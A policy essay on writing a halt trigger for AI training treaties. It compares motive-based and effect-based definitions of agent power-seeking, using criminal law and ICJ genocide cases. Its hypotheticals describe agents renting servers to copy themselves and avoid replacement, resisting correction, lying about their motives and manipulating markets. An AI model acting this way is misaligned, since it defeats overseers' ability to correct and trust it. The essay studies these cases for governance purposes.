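# Motive-based and effect-based definitions of AI power-seeking as treaty triggers

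## What a halt trigger is, and the two ways to define power-seeking

In a halt agreement, states agree to stop or pause specified AI training when a stated condition, called the trigger, comes true. Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model's abilities by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips. Halt agreements concern the training of frontier models, the most capable in the world, most of which come from the United States and China.

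One candidate for the trigger is evidence that AI agents have begun to seek power. An agent here is an AI system that makes plans and carries them out over many steps, often using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a cloud-computing service. Such a system might start to gather money, servers or passwords that nobody meant it to have. States that want to agree in advance to stop training at that point must write down what counts as power-seeking.

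A halt trigger can define power-seeking in two ways. A motive-based trigger requires showing that an agent acquired resources as a means to a goal of its own. An effect-based trigger fires when an acquisition has specified effects, whatever the agent's reason. Criminal law has a similar distinction between crimes that require a guilty state of mind (mens rea) and strict liability offences, which do not.

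### Why a conditional halt, and why power-seeking

A flat ban makes a government give up the benefits of the technology from the first day. A government that doubts the danger gives up much less by promising to stop only if the danger appears. Rivalry is the other reason to make a halt conditional. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side has enough confidence that the other is also holding back. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning indicators, including AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in chip use. When the indicators show a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, "specified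 development steps slow or pause". She would not wait for a model that can already copy itself and evade control, because by then it may be too late to intervene.

AI companies already make similar promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments", under which a company must respond in a set way once a model reaches a predefined level of capability. One company's framework requires it to halt further development if a model reaches the "critical" level of cyber capability. Each of these commitments binds a single company and depends on what a model can do, whereas a power-seeking trigger depends on what an agent has done.

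The case for watching for power-seeking in particular rests on an argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable agent with a faulty objective has a reason to gain power and to resist the people who would correct it. The harm from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, by contrast, is passive. If the argument is right, an agent taking resources without permission is an early sign of a problem that gets harder to fix with time, and it makes sense to stop building stronger agents while the present ones are still easy to switch off.

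*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the usefulness of power is not enough to establish that catastrophe will follow. One would also have to show that agents care so little about the consequences that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. This matters for the trigger because someone persuaded by Carlsmith will see one unauthorised acquisition as the visible start of something larger, while someone persuaded by the objection will want to know why the agent did it before stopping an industry.

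### The proposals, none of them in force

As of early December 2026, no halt agreement between states is in force. The nearest official steps are much smaller. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The reported steps did not include a pause in training. In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). That understanding covers the use of AI in war but not the training of AI systems.

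UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked states for a framework on AI risk within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). US opposition is an obstacle. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his government rejects any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (quoted in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A bill in the US Congress goes further than a conditional halt and would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), but it would not bind other states.

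AI companies are divided over a pause, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is divided internally. In June it suggested a global pause on the most powerful systems and warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, 2026). According to a Fudan University analysis of a laboratory report making the same case, laboratories in several countries would suspend work together, subject to effective verification. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress after OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development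 "both infeasible and undesirable".

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed researchers' proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a threshold of training compute. The proposed thresholds span a ten-thousandfold range, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). They propose a conditional treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers above a threshold and could pause development if the risks were "unacceptable".

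Other drafts use different conditions. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) aims to preserve the option of a halt, which governments could trigger if they came to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) instead addresses what condition should allow states to raise an existing cap on compute.

### "Unduly" and "worrisome"

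The drafts specify compute precisely but are vague about AI systems' conduct. The two texts that come closest to a trigger based on what AI systems do leave the key term undefined.

Chinese and Western scientists signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The statement lists five things that AI systems should never do. The line on power-seeking reads, in full: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence."

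The sentence is ambiguous mainly because of "unduly". An increase in power could be undue because nobody permitted it, because it exceeds what the task needed, or because it is large. The word "to" is also ambiguous. Taking actions *to* increase one's power may mean acting for that purpose, which is a test of motive, or acting with that result, which is a test of effect. The scientists were more definite elsewhere on the list. The line on cyberattacks refers to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the one on self-copying depends on whether a human explicitly approved. They also called for methods to make the red lines measurable before any system was likely to cross them, so they evidently did not think the wording was finished. As written, the sentence is a principle, and a state could not determine from it when it had to stop training.

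The second text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold slightly below the compute used to train several near-frontier models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ban would apply whether or not any agent had misbehaved.

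The conditional part of MIRI's draft treaty governs the monitored runs in the middle. If monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the treaty's agency may pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it deems them safe. The draft does not define "worrisome", and it may not need to if the parties trust the agency to decide. But a trigger that two rivals accept in advance has to work without much trust, because each will suspect the other of judging its competitor's models worrisome and its own fine. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

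### What an agent gains, and for whose goal

A tighter definition requires a few terms. An acquisition occurs when an AI agent gains money, computing power, credentials, access, influence or copies of itself. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. An assigned goal is one that a principal gave the agent, and an own goal is one that no principal gave it. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues because it helps reach a further goal.

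The last two are easy to confuse. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the arena, and the hiders locked them in place so the seekers could not use them. Controlling the blocks was an instrumental goal that served exactly the goal the trainers had assigned.

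*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines power-seeking as a system's tendency to preserve options and acquire resources, regardless of its final goal and whether or not it "wants" power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise uses the term for most of the instrumental goals that theorists expect of AI agents, such as self-preservation and gathering resources. Both usages are broad enough to include a perfectly obedient agent that does these things.

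Carlsmith's definition is narrower. He is concerned with *misaligned* power-seeking, in which a system actively tries to gain or keep power, its designers did not intend this, and the cause is a problem with the system's objectives. In his example, an AI runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when it should also supply town B. This is harmful and misaligned, but it is not power-seeking. The AI would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted when people tried to take control of the grid away from it.

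The third part separates bad objectives from bad performance. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price did something nobody intended, but it was trying to do its job. Carlsmith says he has no rigorous way to tell the two apart, and doubts that the line will always be easy to draw. He suggests that, if necessary, one could drop the talk of alignment and look only at unintended behaviour, or only at catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source. This matters to a treaty drafter because the fallback is close to an effect-based trigger.

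### Two specimen clauses and 100 servers

A motive-based trigger might read as follows, with "covered training" standing for whatever training the treaty lists:

> Each Party shall suspend covered training if an AI agent has made an acquisition without its principal's permission and as a means to a goal that no principal gave it.

And an effect-based one:

> Each Party shall suspend covered training if an AI agent has gained control of more than 50 servers without its principal's permission, whatever its reason.

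A real effect clause would also need limits for money, credentials, copies and the rest, but one limit is enough to show the difference.

Suppose a delivery company asks an agent to recalculate its routes overnight. By morning the agent has rented 100 servers on the company's account without asking anyone. It might have done so because the company's own machines could not have finished in time. It might have misread its instructions, taking a limit of ten servers in all to mean ten for each of the company's ten depots. Or it might have learned from the company's email that a newer system was about to replace it, and rented the servers to hold copies of itself so that it would keep running.

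Only the last of these cases triggers the motive clause. The agent that needed the machines was pursuing an instrumental goal in service of the company's goal. The agent that misread its instructions resembles the trader with the wrong share price, since it was trying to do what it had been told. The agent that copied itself was serving a goal that nobody gave it. But if it copied itself only to keep running until it finished the routes, it was ultimately serving the company's goal, and the clause no longer clearly applies.

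The effect clause treats all three alike. A limit of 50 servers triggers it every time, and a limit of 500 never does. No limit will separate the agent hiding copies of itself from the one working hard on delivery routes, because both rented the same number of servers.

### What a drafter has to settle

Which clause works better depends on the purpose of the halt. If the halt is a response to evidence that current training methods produce agents with goals of their own, then the agent's reason for acting is that evidence, and the self-copying agent should trigger a halt even if it rented a single server. If the halt is meant to keep AI agents from holding so many resources that people could no longer switch them off, then the amount matters, and 100 servers are probably too few, whatever the agent's motive. A limit drafted without choosing between these purposes will serve neither.

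The drafter must also consider what a rival state can verify. An inspector can count 100 rented servers from a cloud provider's invoices, but the reason for renting them is harder to verify. Scher and colleagues write that no one can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice, and most of the available evidence is on the developer's own machines. Under the motive clause, Washington would have to accept or dispute a Chinese company's account of its own agent's reasons, and Beijing would have to do the same with an American company's. If inspectors cannot tell the self-copying agent from the diligent one, the motive clause will in practice not trigger a halt for either.

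Another question is which errors matter more. A false halt is a halt triggered by an acquisition that was not dangerous, such as stopping frontier training in every signatory state because an agent acquired more machines for a route calculation. A missed case is a dangerous acquisition that does not trigger a halt. People will disagree about which acquisitions are dangerous. The diligent agent, for example, may be dangerous even though it looks harmless, because an agent that takes whatever its task requires without asking may take much more when given a bigger task.

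Choosing between the risk of false halts and the risk of missed cases is partly a choice about who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report two opposing views. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify something like a pause, which guards against false halts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, which guards against missed cases. The Beijing scientists also placed the onus on developers. A motive clause could adopt either rule. If the developer had to prove an innocent motive, even the overnight route calculation would halt training unless someone could show why the agent rented the machines.

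## Decide whether motive should matter: what criminal law teaches

A murder prosecutor has to prove the defendant's state of mind, but a parking officer only has to show where the car stood. Legislators decide whether to require proof of a mental state for every offence they create, and a treaty drafter can consider their reasons one by one. Some of those reasons concern blame, and they probably don't apply when a machine did the act and the consequence is a pause in training.

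### Four grades of fault

The clearest scheme is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. More than thirty US states had adopted at least part of it by 1983. The Code ranks guilty states of mind in four grades, from highest to lowest: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Proof of a higher grade satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute names no grade, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness.

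Suppose a technician at a data centre seizes 100 servers for a job of his own. A hospital that keeps its patient records on them loses access for a night. Suppose also that cutting off a hospital's records is a crime.

If he has a grudge against the hospital and takes the servers to cut it off, he acts purposely, because the result is his "conscious object". If he only wants the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but has read the label and is "practically certain" that the records will go down, he acts knowingly. If he knows that some machines probably serve hospitals and goes ahead without checking which, he is reckless, because he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If the risk never occurs to him, though any competent technician would have read the label, he is negligent, provided his failure to notice was a "gross deviation" from reasonable care.

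The harm to the hospital is the same in each case. Now suppose that he did check, and the data centre's register wrongly listed the servers as idle. He has no guilty state of mind of any grade, so under the Code's ordinary rule he has committed no crime.

None of these grades depends on the technician's motive. He acts purposely whether he cuts off the hospital out of spite or because an extortionist is paying him. Mens rea in this ordinary sense is therefore less demanding than a motive-based trigger. The delivery company's three agents all meant to rent 100 servers, but they differed in what they believed about permission. The agent that misread its limit thought it was allowed to rent that many, and under the Code such a mistake is a defence if it rules out the required state of mind. The diligent agent has no such defence if it knew that nobody had approved the rental, and neither does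 the agent that copied itself. The self-copying agent meant to use the copies only if the company replaced it, but under the Code a conditional purpose normally counts as a purpose.

A clause copied from criminal law would therefore cover acquisitions that an agent *knew* its principal had not permitted. It would halt training for the diligent agent and the self-copying one but not for the confused one, which puts it between the two specimen clauses. It would probably also be easier to apply than the motive clause, because an agent's instructions are usually on record and its ultimate goal is not.

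The closest legal parallels to the motive clause are offences that depend on a further purpose. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) gives the example of taking someone's bicycle for a ride, which is theft only if the rider means to keep the bicycle for good. Its financial example is spoofing. Traders place and cancel orders all day, and this becomes a crime only when a trader places large orders intending from the start to cancel them. Acquisitions by AI agents are similar, since renting a server is ordinary for an agent. The bicycle example also suggests a narrower criterion than "a goal of its own", namely whether the agent meant to keep the servers after its task was over.

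### Offences that need no guilty mind

Legislatures also create offences for which the technician who checked the register could be guilty. The terms for these offences vary between countries. Canada's are the clearest, and they come from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), which concerned a city prosecuted for water pollution. In a strict liability offence, the prosecution has to prove only the act, but the accused can avoid conviction by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that they took all reasonable care or made a reasonable mistake about the facts. In an absolute liability offence, proof of the act is enough to convict, even if the accused can show they were not at fault. Strantz's *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* describes strict liability as a middle ground between absolute liability and offences that require mens rea. The careful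 technician would be acquitted under strict liability but convicted under absolute liability.

The words "whatever its reason" make the specimen effect clause an absolute rule. A due diligence defence would soften it by letting a state avoid the halt if it showed that its developer had taken every reasonable precaution. Such a defence is fair to a polluter, but in a halt agreement it would excuse the most alarming cases. When an agent takes servers because a careless developer left passwords exposed, the developer can secure them. When an agent takes servers despite the best known precautions, those precautions do not work, which is a much better reason to stop training.

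One main reason legislatures dispense with the guilty mind is that it is hard to prove. British strict liability offences date from the factory laws of the nineteenth century, when prosecutors could seldom prove what a factory owner knew and so brought few cases. Another reason is the size of the danger. In 1986 the House of Lords ruled against a British pharmacist who had supplied drugs on a forged prescription, although the judges accepted that he was blameless. The rationale was that the misuse of drugs is so harmful that pharmacists should take even unreasonable care.

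The remaining reason to impose liability without proof of fault is that the penalty is light. The *Model Penal Code* mostly confines this absolute liability to "violations", its lowest class of offence, though it also allows it under other statutes if the legislature plainly intended it. In Canada, an absolute liability offence that carries any possibility of prison is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a fishing business could be guilty of possessing undersized lobsters without proof that it knew, but that a person who possessed a drug without knowing what it was committed no offence. German law rejects strict criminal liability altogether.

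Two of these reasons strongly support an effect-based trigger. An AI agent's motives are harder to prove than a factory owner's, and the danger that worries the signatories is greater than that of a forged prescription. But a halt to frontier training is a severe consequence, and courts usually require proof of intent before imposing one.

The standard American example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette, who collected scrap iron in winter, took spent bomb casings that belonged to the government, loading and crushing them in broad daylight. By the Court's account, he told investigators the whole story and said he had thought the casings were abandoned. The Court reversed his conviction for stealing government property, holding that criminal intent was an essential element of the offence. It also held that a judge may not instruct a jury that the law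 presumes intent from a single act. Nobody disputed that Morissette had taken the casings. The case depended entirely on what he believed, as it would for the agent that misread its server limit.

### Blame, and why a halt can do without it

The main justification for mens rea is that punishment requires blame. Nerantzi and Sartor set out several versions of this idea. Some philosophers hold that guilt is what justifies punishment. H. L. A. Hart held that punishment may serve other purposes, such as deterrence, but must not exceed what the offender deserves. Others stress that a conviction publicly condemns someone, so convicting a blameless person is a kind of defamation. Hegel compared punishing people purely for deterrence to raising a stick at a dog. These are all claims about what a state owes the person it condemns.

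Authorities can halt a machine without first establishing that it was to blame, as aviation authorities do when they ground a type of aircraft after a crash. Swiss prosecutors did something comparable with the Random Darknet Shopper, the bot used as the main example in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019). Two artists had programmed it to spend up to $100 in Bitcoin each week on a random item from a dark-web market, and its purchases included fake designer jeans, 200 cigarettes and ten ecstasy pills. The prosecutors in St. Gallen seized the pills and the bot without needing to determine the bot's motive. They returned the bot three months later, when they dropped the case against the artists.

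Most writers also think that punishing machines would be a mistake. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that an AI agent can act intentionally but, like an infant, lack the moral capacities that make blame appropriate. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project similarly places AI agents between persons and things, as agents that can commit crimes intentionally but cannot be guilty of them. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* makes a coherent theoretical case for punishing AI, by analogy with corporate and strict liability, but rejects the idea because of its drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would require.

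If blame is beside the point, the fact that machines cannot be guilty is no objection to a motive-based trigger, because a halt does not require guilt. A treaty also has much less reason to use the criminal standard of proof. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt largely because convicting an innocent person is a grave injustice, and halting an agent is not a conviction. A treaty could reasonably require only proof that an agent probably had a goal of its own.

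### What the cost of a halt changes

Someone might reply that the concern is for the people and states a halt would harm, not for the machine. A halt would idle laboratories, impose large losses on their owners and governments, and suggest to the world that one of the laboratories had lost control of its agent. It seems unfair to impose such losses on people and states without fault.

A halt like the one in the specimen clauses, however, applies to every party, and most of those it affects had nothing to do with the acquisition. If an American company's agent seized the servers, proving that the agent wanted power would not put a Chinese laboratory at fault. Fairness is therefore a weak reason to require fault when everyone has to stop. It would be a stronger reason if the treaty stopped training only in the state whose agent misbehaved, since that halt would look much more like a penalty.

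The cost of a halt matters because the threat of one could deter useful work. In the economic theory of crime, which Nerantzi and Sartor apply to AI agents, the law requires intent to avoid deterring useful activities that occasionally do harm by accident, not because of what offenders deserve. The same reasoning applies to a halt. If any overrun of a server limit could stop training everywhere, companies would restrict their agents far more than safety required, and some governments would refuse to sign. Over-deterrence is the stronger version of the cost objection because it holds even if no one deserves compensation for a halt.

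Motive also matters because it helps predict future harm. Lagioia and Sartor describe two medical robots whose patients die. One followed the accepted protocol and did not know about an allergy. The other gave a drug it knew would be fatal, perhaps to save money on treatment. The effects are identical, but only the second robot is likely to kill again whenever a patient becomes expensive to treat. Lagioia and Sartor write that accidental harm requires extraordinary circumstances, whereas intentional harm requires only that the agent work towards it.

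They add that preventing accidents means restricting a system or improving its foresight, while preventing intentional harm means stopping the system from adopting the harmful aim. This difference seems the best argument for a motive-based trigger, at least if the halt is meant to respond to faulty training methods. The agent that misread its limit needs no such remedy, since the delivery company could fix the problem by rewriting one line of the agent's instructions.

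Motive also matters when an agent fails. In another of Lagioia and Sartor's examples, a robot acting for an insurance company tries to kill an expensive patient, and a nurse intercepts the drug. The patient cannot claim compensation because there was no injury, but criminal law punishes attempts. An effect-based trigger, like compensation law, does not cover failed attempts. An agent that tries to copy itself onto 500 servers and fails at the payment page has acquired nothing, but its attempt is as much evidence of its goals as a success would have been.

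### The agent, the developer and the state

A clause that mentions intent must specify whose. Lagioia and Sartor show the possibilities by varying the story of the shopping bot. If the artists had built a simple bot to buy drugs, they would be the perpetrators and the bot would be an "innocent agent", like a child whom an adult sends to carry a parcel. If the artists had only been careless, their liability would depend on whether the offence covers recklessness or negligence. If they were neither malicious nor careless, and the bot itself satisfied the mental element of the crime, nobody would be liable, because the law does not recognise the bot as a person. Nerantzi and Sartor call this last kind of case "hard AI crime". Criminal lawyers regard such cases as a gap in the law, but they are central to the motive clause.

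Criminal intent and the motive clause still give different results in these cases. Nerantzi and Sartor's example is a trading agent whose owner tells it to maximise profit and which works out for itself that market manipulation is the best way to do so. They argue that the agent has direct intent because it manipulates the market deliberately, as a means to profit. Under the motive clause, the same agent would not trigger a halt, because its owner assigned the goal of profit. Drafters who say they want a "criminal intent" standard for AI agents should specify whether it should cover this agent.

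A state's own intent, which some existing treaties make decisive, raises a separate problem. Suppose a ministry orders an agent to take over a rival's servers. The agent was assigned the goal and has its principal's permission, so neither specimen clause applies. That may be right, since this is a hostile act by a government and weak evidence of what training does to agents. But a developer could then easily avoid both clauses by announcing afterward that it had approved the acquisition. The clauses would be harder to evade if they counted only permission recorded beforehand.

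Developers can be at fault without intending harm. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that criminal law should look at the decision to release a system. A company that knows its agents pursue goals in ways it cannot fully control, and puts them into finance or healthcare without adequate safeguards, may be reckless even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. A company that declines to run stress tests may be wilfully blind, which courts can treat as knowledge. The paper also suggests endangerment offences, which would punish creating the risk whether or not harm followed. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to gather the evidence. It would use an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its capacity for prediction as a proxy for foresight and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care, and then trace responsibility back to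 the people involved.

These proposals are useful for deciding whom to fine but less so for deciding when to halt, because a company's care or recklessness does not determine whether its agent is dangerous. A treaty could include both rules, but the developer's fault belongs in the article on penalties.

### Whether an AI system can intend anything

The motive clause assumes that an agent can have goals, in some sense that an investigator could establish. Lagioia and Sartor think that some agents can. They divide criminal intent into cognition and volition. Cognition means perceiving a situation, understanding it and predicting what will happen next, all of which machines can do. For volition they use the belief-desire-intention model, which began as a theory of human planning and later became a way of building software agents. Such an agent stores beliefs, goals and plans, and it intends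 whichever plan it has selected to carry out. For example, a bot with fifteen minutes to find the cheapest copy of a song comes to believe that a certain seller is cheapest and intends to buy from that seller. Computer scientists have since proposed more formal definitions of intent for algorithms.

If this is right, a motive-based trigger is at least coherent, but the motive still has to be proved. Lagioia and Sartor discuss three methods. An investigator could inspect the agent's internal workings, but the record may be gone, and in a deep neural network the relevant state may be undetectable. This is a serious limitation because the leading agents now run on such networks, which have no labelled store of goals. The investigator could have the agent report on itself, but it might lie if lying served its objectives. Or the investigator could presume, as criminal courts often do, that an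 agent intends the likely and foreseeable consequences of its acts.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would use presumptions and objective standards from the start. They hold that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, and that the law should either ascribe intentions to them or hold the people who build and use them to a standard such as reasonable care. They argue that the law requires proof of a subjective state of mind chiefly to protect liberty and to avoid frightening people out of lawful conduct. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who made online threats understood their effect, because people might otherwise censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear of prosecution.

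Ayres and Balkin's argument favours an effect-based trigger, and it is persuasive for the AI program itself. But it leaves out the companies and states that a halt would affect, and they can be deterred from useful activity. Ayres and Balkin accept this in discussing defamation, where they prefer a negligence rule partly because it would not chill innovation.

Ascribed intent is also less useful for a halt than for a lawsuit. A lawsuit aims to find the right person to pay, and a fictional intent can serve that purpose. A motive test is meant to establish whether the agent really had a goal of its own, which a presumption cannot do. If an agent rents 100 servers, it foreseeably ends up with 100 servers, so one may presume that it meant to have them, but this doesn't show what further goal it had. A motive clause that relied on this presumption would be an effect clause with different wording.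 It would also infer intent from a single act, which the judges in Morissette's case refused to allow.

Gervais and Nay reject the question of whether AI systems "really" have intentions. They regard intent as a tool that the law uses for particular purposes and usually infers from conduct. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' states of mind to them. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a court enforced the sale of a farm because the seller's words and conduct looked serious, although he insisted he had been joking. The drafter of a trigger should therefore list the behaviour that counts as power-seeking for the purpose of the halt, without claiming to describe a mind.

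Gervais and Nay support their view with an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a working web server while the researchers' setup obstructed it with missing software, denied permissions, conflicts and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials, the agent almost never simply repeated a failed command, and it never switched to an easier objective. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once than when conditions were mild, apparently because it then abandoned the broken tools and started afresh. Courts commonly treat this sort of persistence as a sign of purpose, though Gervais and Nay say it does not establish consciousness or moral agency.

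The result only partly supports a motive-based trigger. It shows that investigators could infer from an agent's behaviour that it was pursuing a goal. But in every trial the researchers had assigned the goal and the agent stuck to it, whereas the motive clause is meant to detect agents that pursue goals of their own. If persistence alone were the criterion, an agent that diligently planned routes as instructed would trigger a halt to training in every signatory state. Persistence becomes evidence of an agent's own goal when it continues beyond the assigned task, as when the agent keeps renting servers after the routes are finished or after the company has told it to stop.

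## Learn from treaties that turn on intent and treaties that turn on quantities

Criminal courts routinely infer intent from conduct, but they work within one country, where police can seize records. A halt agreement would need rival governments to accept such inferences about each other. Governments have some experience of this under the Genocide Convention, under which a court must establish a state's intent. Nuclear safeguards avoid the question of intent by counting material. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose, then uses quantities to check whether the stated purpose is believable.

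### Genocide and the only reasonable inference

Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, five acts, such as killing members of a group or preventing births within it, amount to genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". Besides intending to kill, a killer must act "with a view to the destruction of the group", a phrase that Schabas quotes in *Genocide and the International Court of Justice*. Lawyers call this further purpose special intent, or *dolus specialis*. An army that burns villages to drive people out of a province commits grave crimes, but not genocide unless it also aims to destroy the group. The motive clause likewise depends on a further purpose.

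Governments rarely write such an aim down, so the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, usually has to infer it. The Court establishes what the forces did, looks for features that suggest a purpose, such as the scale of the attacks and the choice of victims, and considers what else could explain the conduct. Unless there is convincing evidence of a general plan, a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if that intent is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*).

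The evidence must also be "fully conclusive". In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic considers this the same in practice as proof beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks the Court avoided that phrase because it is associated with criminal trials.

The test was very hard to meet in the first two cases. Bosnia sued in March 1993, and the International Court of Justice gave judgment in February 2007 (*Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*). The Court accepted that Serb forces had killed large numbers of Bosnian Muslims in many places, but it found genocidal intent only at Srebrenica, where they killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. It also held that the killers there were not acting for Serbia, but that Serbia had broken the Genocide Convention by failing to prevent the massacre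 and to punish those responsible. Bosnia had asked the Court to make Serbia produce unredacted minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, but the Court declined.

Croatia sued in July 1999 and lost in February 2015. The Court found that Serb forces had killed and abused Croats, but it concluded that they were trying to drive the Croats out, not to destroy them. It also rejected Serbia's counterclaim over a Croatian offensive in 1995. This case lasted more than fifteen years, and the earlier one almost fourteen. The parties spent years arguing over whether the Court could hear the cases, so the question of intent does not explain all of the delay.

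### What changed in The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in November 2019 over army operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first such ruling against any state. *The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) reports that, by the Court's account, the army killed about 10,000 people.

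The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) groups the evidence of intent under four headings: a general context that included discrimination and hate speech, the selective targeting of the Rohingya, acts that attacked the foundations of the group (sexual violence and the targeting of children), and the scale and systematic nature of the operations. Under the second, the judges considered the burning of Rohingya villages together with the organised settlement of other communities on the same land. An army that was only pursuing insurgents would have little reason to do both.

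Myanmar said it had been fighting an armed group that attacked its police and army posts, but the majority rejected this explanation. According to an unofficial guide to the judgment, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the six dissenters did not doubt that the army had committed serious abuses, but they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each reasonable explanations. Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), sees some truth in the dissenters' complaint that the majority kept the strict test but applied it more flexibly. In the earlier cases the Court could rely on the judgments of a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whereas here it relied mainly on UN fact-finders.

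The vote should worry anyone who plans to let a panel of states decide why an AI agent acted. Klamberg (2026) notes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the judges agreed on an important point of principle but disagreed on which inferences the evidence allowed. Each party had appointed one judge for the case, as ICJ rules permit when a state has no national on the bench. The Gambia's appointee voted with the majority and Myanmar's joined the dissent. That may be a coincidence, but a panel with members chosen by the United States and China could easily divide in the same way.

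The judgment is final, but a later phase of the case will settle the amount of compensation. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done to restore the Rohingya's homes and property, and on the compensation it proposes. Its government has called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). If Myanmar refuses to comply, The Gambia can go to the UN Security Council, where, as Amos writes, China and Russia have long shielded Myanmar's generals.

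### What the genocide cases suggest for a motive clause

A motive clause that used the ICJ's test would rarely trigger a halt. For example, the delivery company's agent copied itself to avoid being replaced, but the developer might reply that it was making backups so that a crash would not interrupt the route calculation. If that explanation is reasonable, the agent's wish to survive is no longer the only reasonable inference, and training continues. However, the ICJ also holds that the certainty it requires depends on the seriousness of the allegation. By that principle, a halt could go ahead on weaker evidence because it accuses nobody of a crime.

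Drafters could also copy a clarification from the 2026 judgment. As Milanovic explains, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it need not be the only intent. An army can mean both to expel a people and to destroy it. Klamberg argues that courts should therefore check whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and, if it does, whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. The same applies to an agent that copies itself both to finish the routes and to avoid being switched off. The specimen motive clause does not cover mixed goals. If it included acquisitions made "wholly or partly" for a goal of the agent's own, the developer would have to do more than show that the copies were useful for the routes.

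The Court can issue interim orders much faster than judgments. In January 2020, ten weeks after The Gambia filed its case, the Court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and to preserve evidence. It could do this because it did not yet have to decide whether Myanmar had genocidal intent, a decision that took almost seven more years.

Myanmar did not fully obey the order. The Court found that the state had broken its duty to preserve evidence, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a case history by the IIMM, the UN mechanism that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. Where a case depends on intent, the state under suspicion gains a lot by losing its records, and AI developers hold most of the records of their agents' behaviour.

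### Nuclear safeguards and "purposes unknown"

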